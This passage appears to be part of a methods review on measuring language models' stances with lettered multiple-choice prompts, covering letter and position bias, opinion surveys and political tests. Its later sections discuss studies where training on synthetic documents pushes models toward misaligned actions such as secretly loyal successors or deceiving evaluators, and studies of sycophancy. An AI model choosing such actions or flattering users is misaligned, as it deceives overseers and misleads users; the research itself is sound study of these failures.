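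GPT-5.6-Luna would pass the usual test, since its apparent bias is indistinguishable from zero. But when it answered with letters, it strongly tended to affirm, whether the question asked about approving or opposing. The effect recurred with other pairs of labels and at every level of reasoning, with values between 0.16 and 0.42. In an ordinary yes-or-no question, the word "yes" always goes with the affirmative verdict, so a bias against the word could cancel a bias toward affirming. The tendency to affirm may also arise only when the model has to translate its answer into a label.

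A follow-up experiment limits what one can conclude from the 0.42. Huang rewrote the whole question to propose the opposite action, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". With the same model, verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, depending on the labels, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The word component went from −0.03 to −0.29. Much of the attachment therefore depends on the verbs "approve" and "oppose", which are not perfect opposites, rather than on a general readiness to affirm.

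For comparison, Huang measured the stance in two ways that avoid a choice between two answers. The models rated each action's acceptability on numerical scales. They also generated free-text replies about what they would do, which other models classified. The ratings and the classified replies agreed well in the 21 configurations with both measures (median correlation 0.87).

All ten models are post-trained assistants, and Huang sampled answers from them instead of reading probabilities. The difference in method matters less than the difference in training. In two open models, also post-trained, Huang found that the sampled answers agreed closely with the computed probabilities. But the table doesn't show how large the components are in a base model. Bhatt and Ivanova's paired comparisons suggest that some could be larger, because the base models usually favoured particular answers more than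 their instruction-tuned versions did.

The design does carry over. A researcher can give a base model the same eight prompts as plain text and apply the arithmetic to the log-odds, without any sampling. The independent checks are harder to reproduce, because a base model's free-text reply may be a continuation in someone else's voice. A small base model may also respond little to whether the verb is "approve" or "oppose" and so answer both questions alike, which is less likely in an assistant. The calculation would then give a stance of zero and a bias, when the actual cause is that the model has not understood the question.

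### Where the simple model fails

Two answer orders give two numbers, and the additive model has two unknowns, so some values of *s* and *b* always fit the numbers exactly. Testing whether stance and bias are additive requires more prompts than unknowns.

A bias that varies from question to question does no harm if the researcher asks every question in both orders, because each question's own *b* then cancels. Good evidence suggests that the bias does vary. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated comparisons from political science using Jev, a model that returns its choices as probabilities. In two of the studies, reversing the order changed the winner about equally often (8.8% and 8.5%), but the model leaned towards the second statement in one study and had almost no overall lean in the other.

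Huang tested this more directly by using Claude Haiku 4.5's results on the original dilemmas to predict its biases on ten new ones. The word component averaged −0.49, compared with a predicted −0.44, and the position component averaged −0.32, compared with a predicted −0.37. The predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, so an average bias can be quite stable even when it doesn't reliably predict the bias on a single question.

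This is a problem for methods that estimate the bias on some questions and subtract it from others. Zheng and colleagues found that their priors transferred reasonably well between school and university subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. Bhatt and Ivanova's corrections rarely transferred, so for a moral survey it is safer to reverse every question than to use a correction estimated on other questions.

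A bias that depends on content is more serious. Suppose the letter A adds 1.0 to the log-odds for freezing when it labels that option, but only 0.4 to the log-odds for letting the friend gamble when it labels that one. A model with no stance then has log-odds for freezing of 1.0 in one order and −0.4 in the other. These average 0.3, which looks like a mild preference for freezing. In general, the error is half the difference between the two letter effects, and repeating the same two orders will not reveal it, however many times it is done.

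Lists with the letters out of order test whether the influences are additive. If they are, these lists must have the same average as the ordinary ones. In the earlier example with separate letter and position preferences, the two ordinary lists average 0.2, and so do the two that begin with B. If the lists that begin with B had averaged 0.5, the size of the stance would have depended on the labelling, and neither average would be trustworthy.

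Longer lists also allow a test of whether position bias is additive. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that if an option's score is the sum of a content part and a position part, averaging log-probabilities over all rotations removes position bias exactly, while averaging probabilities does not. They tested log-probability averaging on 11 instruction-tuned models, using two classification tasks with 20 options each. Before the correction, reversing the list changed the answer on 33% of the items in both tasks. Afterwards, it still changed 14% in one task and 18% in the other. If the bias were perfectly additive, no answers would have changed. Rotation puts every option in every position, but it doesn't even out the influence that neighbouring options have on one another.

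On a task with two options, the correction reduced the changes from 18% to zero. This is not evidence for additivity, because the two rotations of a two-item list are its only two orders, so reversing the list yields the same pair of prompts.

Huang's eight-prompt design can also detect some of these interactions. With the labels A and B, the components that measure how much the stance depended on the labelling or the printed order were below 0.1 in size in all 23 configurations, which is small compared with the largest biases. But these components are averages over the dilemmas, so interactions in opposite directions would cancel.

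Saturation occurs when the probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that a further push hardly shows. Huang fits the answers with

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{w}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where *θ* is the stance from the numerical ratings, *m* is the shift caused by the format and *w* describes how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other. (Huang writes *s* for *w*.) This is the additive model again, with *θ*/*w* as the stance and *m*/*w* as the bias. When *θ* is far from zero, both forms of the question get the same answer and the bias is invisible. It reappears on dilemmas where the model is nearly undecided.

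A small average bias can therefore have different causes. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still hardly shifted, so its low score probably reflects real resistance to bias. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three. According to the fit, its low score comes from two sizeable shifts in opposite directions, one towards "no" and one towards the first printed answer, which were mostly hidden on the other 15 dilemmas.

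Saturation can remove all information about the stance from sampled answers. If a researcher draws eight answers in each order from the model with *s* = 1 and *b* = 4, there is a 64% chance that all 16 will be "A", with no sign of the stance. The stance can still be recovered from a base model's log-odds, because the probability 0.993 is closer to 1 than 0.047 is to 0.

However, log-odds are very sensitive to small changes in probability near 0 and 1. If the probability in the first order were 0.999 instead of 0.993, the log-odds would be 7 instead of 5, and the estimated stance would double from 1 to 2. The average of the probabilities would hardly change. Averaging log-odds is reliable only to the extent that stance and bias still add up when one letter has almost all the probability. An estimate of *s* that is small compared with *b* therefore deserves little confidence.

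The direction of a preference may be more reliable than its size. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) interpreted differences between logits as differences in how much a model values two investments. Across twelve models, the ranking of the investments was relatively stable, but moving an option in the list, or adding a third option that was plainly worse than one of the others, could change the strength of the preference. These changes altered the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent.

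## Opinion surveys and political tests

Researchers used opinion polls early on to interpret a base model's letter probabilities as views. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by Pew Research, a US polling organisation, and compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with low incomes, moderate politics and a Protestant or Catholic faith. The researchers do not think the models hold opinions, and suggest that the base models resemble one another because they learned from similar groups of internet writers.

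### How the agreement scores work

For each question, Santurkar and colleagues took the probabilities of the option letters, left out the option "Refused" and renormalized the rest. Most of the answers form a scale, such as "A great deal" to "Not at all", so they measured how far probability has to move along that scale to turn the model's distribution into the group's. This is the Wasserstein distance *W*. With *N* options, the agreement on one question is

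$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

A score of 1 means identical distributions, and 0 means that the two sides chose opposite ends of the scale. The table gives the average scores for three base models and for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model with further training on human feedback:

| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | j1-jumbo (base) | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.661 |
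| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.814 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.785 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.828 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.708 |

The base models favour the same groups, but by small margins. Ada's scores for moderates and for very liberal people differ by only 0.03. Ada has the highest score in every row, although it is the smallest of the nine models, with 350 million parameters. When the prompt described a group and asked the model to answer as a member of it, most models moved somewhat closer to that group, but ada did not, so a model can evidently score high without responding to what the prompt says.

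Only 1.5% of the people in the polls refused to answer, but the four base models put 13 to 21% of their letter probability on the option "Refused". An even spread over the letters would give it 17 to 33%, since the questions typically have three to six options including "Refused", so the base models barely distinguished refusing from answering.

Santurkar and colleagues checked for format effects. The answer letters received at least 30% of the total probability on average, and the same groups ranked highest when they shuffled each question's options or added instructions to the prompt.

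### Census questions and the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the method on 25 non-opinion questions from the 2019 American Community Survey. They used 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, including base models from the GPT-2, GPT-3, Pythia, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. A model that reflected the US population would split its probability almost evenly when asked a person's sex, and would put most of it on "No" when asked whether the person had given birth in the past 12 months.

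They measured how evenly a model spreads its probability over *k* options by the normalized entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

Normalized entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 if one option has all the probability. With the options in the census's order, a base model's entropy was similar for both questions and for the rest of the survey. It depended much more on the model's size, rising roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. The researchers therefore suspected that the models were reacting to the format and not to the questions.

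They then presented the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders for the longest lists, while keeping the letters in alphabetical sequence. From the average probability of "A" over these orders, they calculated each model's A-bias:

$$\text{A-bias} = \bar{P}(\text{“A”}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

A-bias is 0 for a model without a preference and 0.5 for one that always answers A to two-option questions. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was particularly strong in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. Instruction-tuned models had about as much A-bias as base models.

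Because A always came first, this measure combines letter preference and position preference. The researchers then ran another experiment with GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and Llama models, in which they shuffled letters and positions independently. The preference for A was generally stronger than the preference for the first position, especially in the smaller models. Position preference declined as models got larger, but letter preference remained common at all sizes. This is more direct evidence than Zheng and colleagues had that letters matter more than positions in base models.

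To find out why models prefer A, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced the label B with I, which starts English sentences even more often than A does. The small models then preferred I. Quizzes rarely use I as one of two labels, so unbalanced answer keys can hardly explain this. The result supports the idea that the preference comes from how common a letter is in ordinary text. The researchers also tried labels with more similar frequencies, beginning with R, S, N and L. Letter preference became somewhat less common, but position preference grew considerably stronger. Replacing A and B with less familiar letters in a survey may therefore only exchange letter bias for position bias.

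The researchers then averaged each answer's probability over all the orders. After this, the base models' answers had a normalized entropy of about 1 for every question and model size, and were closer to an even split than to the answers of the US population or any single state. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but they were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. Changing the prompt, for example to an interview between "Interviewer" and "Me", did not alter these findings.

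### Why even answers resemble some groups

If a model spreads its probability evenly whatever the question, its agreement with a group depends only on how evenly that group's own answers are spread. Suppose that two groups answer a question with four ordered options as follows (the figures are invented):

| Group | A | B | C | D | Agreement with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 30% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.95 |
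| Mostly united | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.70 |

A model that ignored the question and gave each letter 25% would appear to share the views of the divided group.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real surveys. The more evenly a group's answers were spread, the more closely the models seemed to agree with it. The pattern held for the census, for the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and for about 2,300 questions from international surveys covering 60 countries. In the Pew data, people with low incomes gave the most evenly spread answers of any income group, as did moderates among ideological groups and Protestants and Catholics among religious groups. People over 65 gave the least evenly spread answers of any age group, as did widowed people among marital-status groups. Santurkar and colleagues had found that all the models represented these two groups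 poorly. On the Pew questions, every model that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested agreed more with an even split than with any of the 60 demographic groups.

This also explains why shuffling the options did not change the ranking of the groups. Shuffling changes an option's letter, but not how divided a group is. The base models also tended to agree with the same groups across topics more often than most of the tuned models did. Answers spread evenly across the options would produce this consistency wherever the same groups are the most divided, so it is not necessarily evidence of a coherent outlook.

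Before averaging, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models were exceptions to the pattern on the Pew questions. With the options in their usual order, something other than the evenness of their answers affected which groups these models resembled. It could have been a real leaning or a format bias, but it disappeared after averaging. All three are tuned models, so they don't support the claim about base models. For the base models, the explanation requires only that their answers are nearly even, whatever the reason. The reason does matter, however, for whether a base model has any stance on the questions.

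### Whether even answers show that a model has no stance

Averaging probabilities over different orders can hide a stance when the letter preference is strong, as the earlier derivation showed. For the same model as there, with a stance of 1 (73% for the favoured option) and a combined letter and position preference *b*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would have seen these entropies:

| Bias *b* | Entropy, favoured option at A | Entropy, favoured option at B | Entropy after averaging |
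|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.999 |

The last row resembles what the small base models did on the census. Their averages could be even with or without a clear preference, so the result doesn't show whether they had a stance. Models of this size often can't bind letters to answers, in which case their letter probabilities may contain no preference to recover.

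This objection applies less to the larger base models. Their entropy was often close to 1 even before averaging, with the options in a single fixed order. In the additive model, this means that stance and bias add up to nearly zero in that order. Both could still be large and cancel out, but the bias would have to cancel a different stance on each question, which is unlikely. Both are probably small, and a small bias has little effect on the average. A bias of 0.4 would raise the probability of "A" from 50% to about 60% in a model with no stance, but it would lower the average for a stance of 1 only from 73% to 72%. That stance would still have given an entropy of about 0.85.

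An independent study of order effects points the same way, at least for the largest Llama 2 model. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, repeated experiments from survey research in which a change in the questionnaire is known to influence people. One of these changes reverses the order of the answers. These are their scores for the effect of answer order, where a positive score is meant to indicate the human tendency to favour answers near the top:

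| Llama 2 version | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +24.9 | +45.8 | +5.1 |
| Chat | −9.8 | −9.3 | −0.5 |

The order bias is large in the two smaller base models and much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter one, although it does not decline steadily with size. The chat versions differ from their base models in both the size and the sign of the bias. The printed formula leaves some doubt about what the sign means, so the direction of the bias is less certain than the difference between versions. Researchers who compare opinions before and after chat training using only one order could therefore mistake a change in order bias for a change in views.

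Even for the larger models, an entropy of "about 1" does not rule out a mild preference. A 60 to 40 split has an entropy of 0.97, and a 55 to 45 split has 0.99. Either would be a notable majority in a human poll. Entropy also does not measure the direction of a preference, so it cannot show whether small leanings consistently follow the content of the questions. A more sensitive test of a stance would be to average the log-odds and check whether the result reverses when the question is reversed.

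Weak binding may also cause some of the larger models, such as GPT-3, to answer evenly, but this is less likely for Llama 3 70B, which handles lettered science questions well. The census questions are also an odd test of a stance, because they concern an unspecified person's sex, income or health insurance. A model that answers them evenly fails to reproduce the population's statistics, but it may still favor a side on abortion or taxes. The similar results on the Pew questions are more relevant, and make it unlikely that the larger base models have strong preferences that letter scoring can detect. The models could still have mild preferences, or preferences that the format suppresses.

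### How a preference for the first answer becomes a political position

The Political Compass Test is a popular online questionnaire that uses people's answers to 62 statements to place them on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. Both axes run from −10 to +10. Each statement has the same four answer options, from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out the test's unpublished scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting a linear model to the scores. The model's typical error on held-out sets of answers was less than 0.004 points.

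They found that always choosing the first answer, "Strongly disagree", gives a score of about 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis. A model with no political leaning but a strong preference for the letter A or the first position would therefore appear clearly authoritarian.

Debevc and colleagues attribute the shift to the number of statements, since 43 count towards the social axis and only 18 towards the economic one. The number cannot fully explain it, because if half of the social statements were libertarian and half authoritarian, with equal weights, the effects of disagreeing with all of them would cancel out. The score of +4.36 means that, on balance, the test counts disagreement as authoritarian.

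The study covers eight instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, and its "base" condition only means that the prompt assigns no political persona. But the +4.36 is a property of the questionnaire, so it applies to base models as well. The census study showed that small base models tend to answer A almost regardless of the question. Such a model would appear authoritarian when the answers are in their standard order. If further training weakened its preference for A, the tuned version would appear more libertarian even if its political leaning had not changed.

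To cancel out preferences for a position or label, Debevc and colleagues use four arrangements that reverse the answers, the labels or both, and average the probabilities. A model that always picks the first answer or the same label then scores at the centre, as does one that guesses. They therefore warn that a score near the centre does not prove moderate views, and they suspect that their smallest models fail to respond to the statements consistently. Because they average probabilities, a strong letter preference could also hide a real leaning and produce a score near the centre.

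The four arrangements do not remove a preference for the answer "Strongly agree" regardless of its position. If always choosing the first answer averages out to the centre, always choosing "Strongly agree" must score about −4.36 on the social axis, well on the libertarian side. Most models in the study leaned towards the libertarian left. A general tendency to agree could have contributed to the libertarian part of that result, but not to the left-wing part, because such answers cancel out on the economic axis.

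Chance also matters when a researcher samples one answer per statement instead of using probabilities. Under the reconstructed scoring rule, scores from random answers have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis, so a base model that answered at random could easily score 2 points to the left or right in a single run.

### Opinions in written answers

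Researchers can also look for political stances in base models by using free-text answers instead of letter scoring. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) had models respond to 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They used a trained classifier to sort the answers into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated. To control for a tendency to agree with any statement, they also wrote a version of each statement with the opposite political position. For example, they paired a statement in favour of a strong leader unconstrained by parliament with one in favour of a democratic leader who works with parliament. A model that agrees with both has no political leaning by their measure.

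Faulborn and colleagues collected 88,110 answers from 11 models, four of them base models, using ten ways of introducing the statements, three versions of each and three runs. Instruction-tuned models were generally further to the left than base models, but the scores were often unstable across prompts. To keep the labels reliable, the researchers discarded the third of the answers on which the classifier was less than 90% confident. If base models more often produce text that doesn't clearly respond to the statement, this filter would remove more of their answers, and the remaining ones may not be typical.

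*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that base models have stable leanings. The study tested three base models (Pythia-12B, Falcon2-11B and OLMo3-7B) whose training data is public and mostly does not overlap. The models responded to 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. Each statement had six versions, including three paraphrases, a negation and an inverted form, and each version appeared with 12 different instructions. The study sampled 30 answers per prompt, or 2,160 per statement, and combined them into a score between −1 and 1 for each of eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. A score near zero means the model's answers vary between agreeing and disagreeing.

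They then randomly sampled documents from the training data and had another language model classify whether each one supported or opposed the same policies. Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in the base models' data. Across the eight issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models (*r* = 0.88), and most of the base models showed this relationship before any further training.

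A letter preference cannot explain this result, because the scores come from generated answers rather than the probabilities of A and B. Random answers would not track the balance of opinion in the training data either. The six versions of each statement only partly control for a tendency to agree. Only two of them reverse the statement's meaning, so if all six count equally, a model that always agreed would still get a third of the maximum score. But this tendency would produce the right pattern across issues only by coincidence. The more serious limitations are that eight issues are few data points for a correlation, and that an average over an issue can hide inconsistent answers to its individual statements.

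In the census study, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged the letter probabilities of Pythia base models and found nearly even answers, including on the Pew opinion questions. Ceron and colleagues instead looked for political stances in written answers, and Pythia-12B was one of the models they tested. The two studies used different questions, so they do not directly contradict each other, but together they suggest that an even split between letters may reflect the format more than the model.

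*Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how political wording affects ten models, found that free-text answers varied more from run to run than multiple-choice answers did. This was partly because another model has to score the text, and for some measures the result depended on which model did the scoring. Changing the terms had a larger effect on multiple-choice answers in nine of the ten models, while changing the premise of the question had a larger effect on free-text answers in eight.

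Researchers can also train a model to predict survey answers more accurately. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned models on 3,362 poll questions and the answers different groups gave. This reduced the gap between predicted and actual answers by up to 46% compared with other methods, and the improvement carried over to surveys outside the training data. Such a model is useful for predicting what a group thinks, but not for finding out which opinions the base model favoured, because the training replaces the model's own distribution over the answers with the group's.

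## Tests of AI behaviour and sycophancy in base models

Researchers also use lettered options to ask how an AI system would behave. Tice and colleagues did this to test whether training on text about AI makes a model more likely to choose harmful actions. They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter base model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. The first version had ordinary web text, and the second had the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The third had ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems take misaligned actions in high-stakes situations. The fourth had the same proportion of synthetic documents, but the AI systems in them take aligned actions.

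The test consists of 4,174 scenarios written by Claude Opus 4.5, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new model follow its developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Of the scenarios, 2,671 are based on articles, blog posts and podcasts, and the synthetic documents describe similar situations. The other 1,503 are based on a textbook. No synthetic documents were based on these, so they test whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

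Every prompt tells the model that it is an AI, lists the actions as (A) and (B), and ends with "Answer: (". Tice and colleagues used four formats, which differ in details such as a heading above the list, and gave each in both orders. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, averaged over these eight prompts:

| Training data | Article scenarios (%) | Held-out scenarios (%) |
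|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 |
| Misalignment documents at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 |
| Alignment documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Alignment documents at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The rows marked "at the end" are additional models that were trained on synthetic documents only in a final billion tokens, half of which came from those documents. This changed the models' answers more than spreading ten times as many documents over all of training did.

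### How far order bias could move the rates

Some prompts produced a strong order bias, but on most prompts the base models chose the first option between 40 and 60% of the time. The unfiltered model, the baseline for the comparisons, had the largest bias.

The effect on the misalignment rates can be estimated, although what follows is an inference and not a result from the paper. Suppose that a model picks the same letter in both orders on a fraction *f* of the scenarios, and that *m* is its misalignment rate on the rest. As with the counted choices earlier, the reported rate is then

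$$\text{rate} = (1 - f)\,m + \tfrac{1}{2} f$$

Order bias can therefore only pull the rate towards 50%, so it can't produce the 9% rate of the model trained on alignment documents. The letter can have decided at most 18% of that model's answers, because half of those answers would count towards the 9%. For the model with alignment documents at the end, the limit is about 2%.

Letter preference could have shifted the baseline, but probably not by much. If the unfiltered model chose the first option 60% of the time, and any letter preference was always for the same letter, then the letter decided 20% of scenarios (*f* = 0.2), and the rate without them is 44% instead of 45%. With a first-option share of 80%, it would be 38%. The share would have to be about 87% to explain the whole gap between the unfiltered model and the filtered model's 31%. However, a model that prefers A in some scenarios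 and B in others can have a first-option share near 50% even if the letter decides most of its answers. The flip rate that Ok and colleagues use would reveal this.

The rise from 45 to 51% with misalignment documents throughout training is the weakest result. A model that became less responsive to content would also drift towards 50%, and the rate did not rise at all on the held-out scenarios. The baseline is also somewhat uncertain, since a December 2025 draft by Tice and colleagues reported 41% for the unfiltered model. That model had no synthetic documents, so the four-point difference must come from another change in the test or the training. The 73.5% for misalignment documents at the end is much better evidence that such documents can make a model favour misaligned actions, because no order bias can push a balanced average that far above one half.

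However, reversing the options does not change their wording. Claude wrote both sets of scenarios, and the aligned actions may share phrases with the alignment documents. If so, the model could favour those actions because their wording is familiar, even on the held-out scenarios. Tice and colleagues found that fictional stories about virtuous AI worked much less well than the synthetic documents, and suggest that the main reason may be the documents' similarity to the test. Rewording the options would help to show whether the 9% reflects a preference for aligned conduct or for familiar wording.

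### Practising the format before the test

Before the test, all the models also trained on about a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to learn the format. These questions were part of midtraining, a 50-billion-token stage that followed the main training and used longer, higher-quality texts.

There is a good case for giving every version this practice, because a model of this size may not be able to match letters to answers without it. All four versions could then have scored close to 50% whatever they had learned about AI. Since every version had the practice, it can't by itself explain why one scores 9% and another 45%. Many recent base models were trained on exam questions anyway, and here the amount is known and is the same for every version.

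But the practice may change what the absolute rates mean. Quiz questions teach a model that one option is correct and that its letter comes next. In the scenario about the successor model, the misaligned option includes deceiving the evaluators, so the answer an examiner would want is easy to guess. A model could choose the aligned action because it predicts that an AI would behave that way or because that option looks like the right answer to a quiz, and the letter probabilities would be the same in both cases.

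Tice and colleagues tested their models just before midtraining and every 2,000 steps during it, and also tracked the preference for the first option. Most rates settled early. The rate for the model trained on misalignment documents throughout fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps, although the proportion of such documents had not changed, and the researchers have no explanation for this. Letter preference alone can't explain it, because a model whose answers depended only on the letter would have started at 50%, and this model probably started well above that, since it fell substantially and ended at 51%. The quiz questions might have moved it towards the answers an examiner would want, but the other new texts were introduced and the learning rate was reset at the same time. Training one version without the quiz questions, and scoring the full text of the actions, would separate these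 causes.

The ranking of the base models also did not hold after further training. The models were all trained identically as assistants and then tested with a prompt saying that they were AI assistants. The model whose earlier training included misalignment documents throughout chose the misaligned action 27% of the time, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The prompts for the base models and the assistants were worded differently, so comparing the assistants with each other is more informative than comparing each model's rate before and after this training.

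### Two early results on sycophancy

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, tested Anthropic's models for sycophancy with invented biographies. In one, Alice, a language researcher, says she disagrees with the claim that most recent research on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track. She then asks whether the assistant agrees with the claim, with the options "(A) Agree" and "(B) Disagree". Larger models sided with the user far more often than smaller ones. The amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback made little difference, and even base models, which had none, showed the effect. Perez and colleagues found this worrying but perhaps to be expected, because online discussions are often between people with similar views.

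The blogger nostalgebraist was surprised that a base model would assign such a high probability to an unknown "Assistant" agreeing with the user. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), he tested OpenAI's models on the questions about language research. The base model davinci gave the user's side an average probability of 53.7%, and the newer davinci-002 gave 53.5%. Agreement did not grow with size. Two models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic. Leo Gao of OpenAI reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4 on 1,000 questions.

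In comments on the Alignment Forum copy of the post, readers looked for differences in method. One of the original study's authors pointed out that the study had counted how often the agreeing answer was more probable, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. When nostalgebraist tried counting, the results were very similar. Another reader noticed that the original prompts ended with "I believe the best answer is", while nostalgebraist's did not. With that ending, davinci rose to 56.7% and davinci-002 fell to 52.6%. A third suggestion was that Anthropic's supposed base models had already learned to imitate a helpful assistant, but Ethan Perez had said they had no such training.

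The remaining difference is between the models themselves, and their training data is the obvious suspect. Nobody outside the two companies can check this.

### Why a model ruled by letters scores 50%

Letter preference can affect a sycophancy test in different ways, depending on whether the agreeing answers are spread evenly over the letters. Suppose that a model chooses A with probability *α* whatever the question, and that the agreeing answer is at A in a fraction *q* of the questions. Then

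$$\text{agreement} = q\,\alpha + (1 - q)(1 - \alpha)$$

If the answer that agrees with the user is A on half of a set of two-option questions, a model that chooses letters without regard to the user's view will agree 50% of the time, however often it chooses A. If the agreeing answer is A on 60% of the questions, such a model will agree 59% of the time if it chooses A 93% of the time. If the agreeing answer is A on only 40%, the same model will agree 41% of the time. An uneven answer key could therefore produce as much apparent agreement as GPT-4's base model showed.

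In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) found a 93% preference for answer A in Gemma 2 27B Instruct, an assistant, on the philosophy questions from Perez and colleagues' test. They therefore showed each of 300 questions with the answers in both orders. Gemma agreed with the user 59.7% of the time, and another assistant, Qwen 3 32B, did so 84% of the time. Part of this gap could come from Gemma's letter preference, which pulls its score towards 50%, rather than from a greater willingness to disagree.

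Another way to balance the letters is to assign them at random. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a project on predicting how training data changes a model's behaviour, does this with 200 four-option questions for each of several failures, including sycophancy and power-seeking. A model that always answers A should then choose the bad option about 25% of the time. With only 200 questions, independent random draws could easily put that figure between 19% and 31%. Asking every question in every order removes this error but takes four or more times as many prompts.

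Balance prevents a letter preference from looking like sycophancy, but the preference can still hide it. As explained earlier, a strong letter preference can leave both of nostalgebraist's statistics close to 50% even if the model leans towards agreeing. His scores for davinci may therefore be weak evidence about sycophancy, especially since the largest GPT-3 models were poor at answering by letter. GPT-4's base model presumably handled the format much better, so its 56.7% is stronger evidence that some capable base models lean only slightly towards agreeing with users.

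### The same questions with written answers

Newer base models agree with the user more often when researchers let them write their own answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave three base models the biographies and questions from Perez and colleagues' test, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each reply took the user's side. SmolLM3 3B agreed in 71.4% of its replies, OLMo 3 7B in 71.6% and Llama 3.1 8B in 72.1%. The assistants built from these models agreed in 92 to 94% of their replies.

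A letter preference is unlikely to explain figures of about 72%, because it would move them towards 50% if the options were balanced. But Yang and colleagues discarded replies that had no clear conclusion. Base models probably write more of these, so discarding them may inflate the measured rate of agreement. A base model may also continue the user's description of herself instead of answering as someone else, and the judge could count that as agreement.

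In Yang and colleagues' other tests, the difference between base models and assistants depended on the kind of sycophancy. When a user disputed a correct answer about mathematics or medicine, the base models abandoned it in 59 to 78% of cases and the assistants in 43 to 68%. Each base model did so more often than its own assistant. On a test of flattering or evasive personal advice, the base models scored 41 to 53% and the assistants 74 to 87%.

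### Repeating a letter or deferring to a person

A model may choose the answer a user suggests because the user mentioned it rather than out of deference. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in five families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a factual question and measured how far it moved the log-odds between the model's own answer and the suggested one. They kept the options in the same order with and without the sentence, so any constant letter preference cancels out.

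The neutral comparison sentence "One of the listed options is B" raised the probability of B in every model, although it recommends nothing. Depending on the model, it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's recommendation. In the base models, an unreliable stranger's recommendation moved the answer about as much as the neutral sentence did. The user's own opinion or a professor's raised the log-odds by about 1 more than the neutral sentence did, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Base models therefore give some weight to who is speaking, but a test without the neutral sentence would overstate that weight.

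The opinion questions may need a similar control. Alice's biography contains the word "disagree", and the option that agrees with her is "Disagree". A model that tends to repeat words would therefore look sycophantic. Reversing the order of the options would not reveal this bias, because the word moves with its option. A biography in which Alice reports a colleague's disagreement without taking a side would help measure it.

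Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. An answer changes only if the suggestion moves the log-odds by more than the original answer's lead. Further training increased that lead two- to twentyfold, so the assistants mostly changed fewer answers than the base models after a single suggestion, even though the suggestion moved the assistants' log-odds at least as far in most model families.

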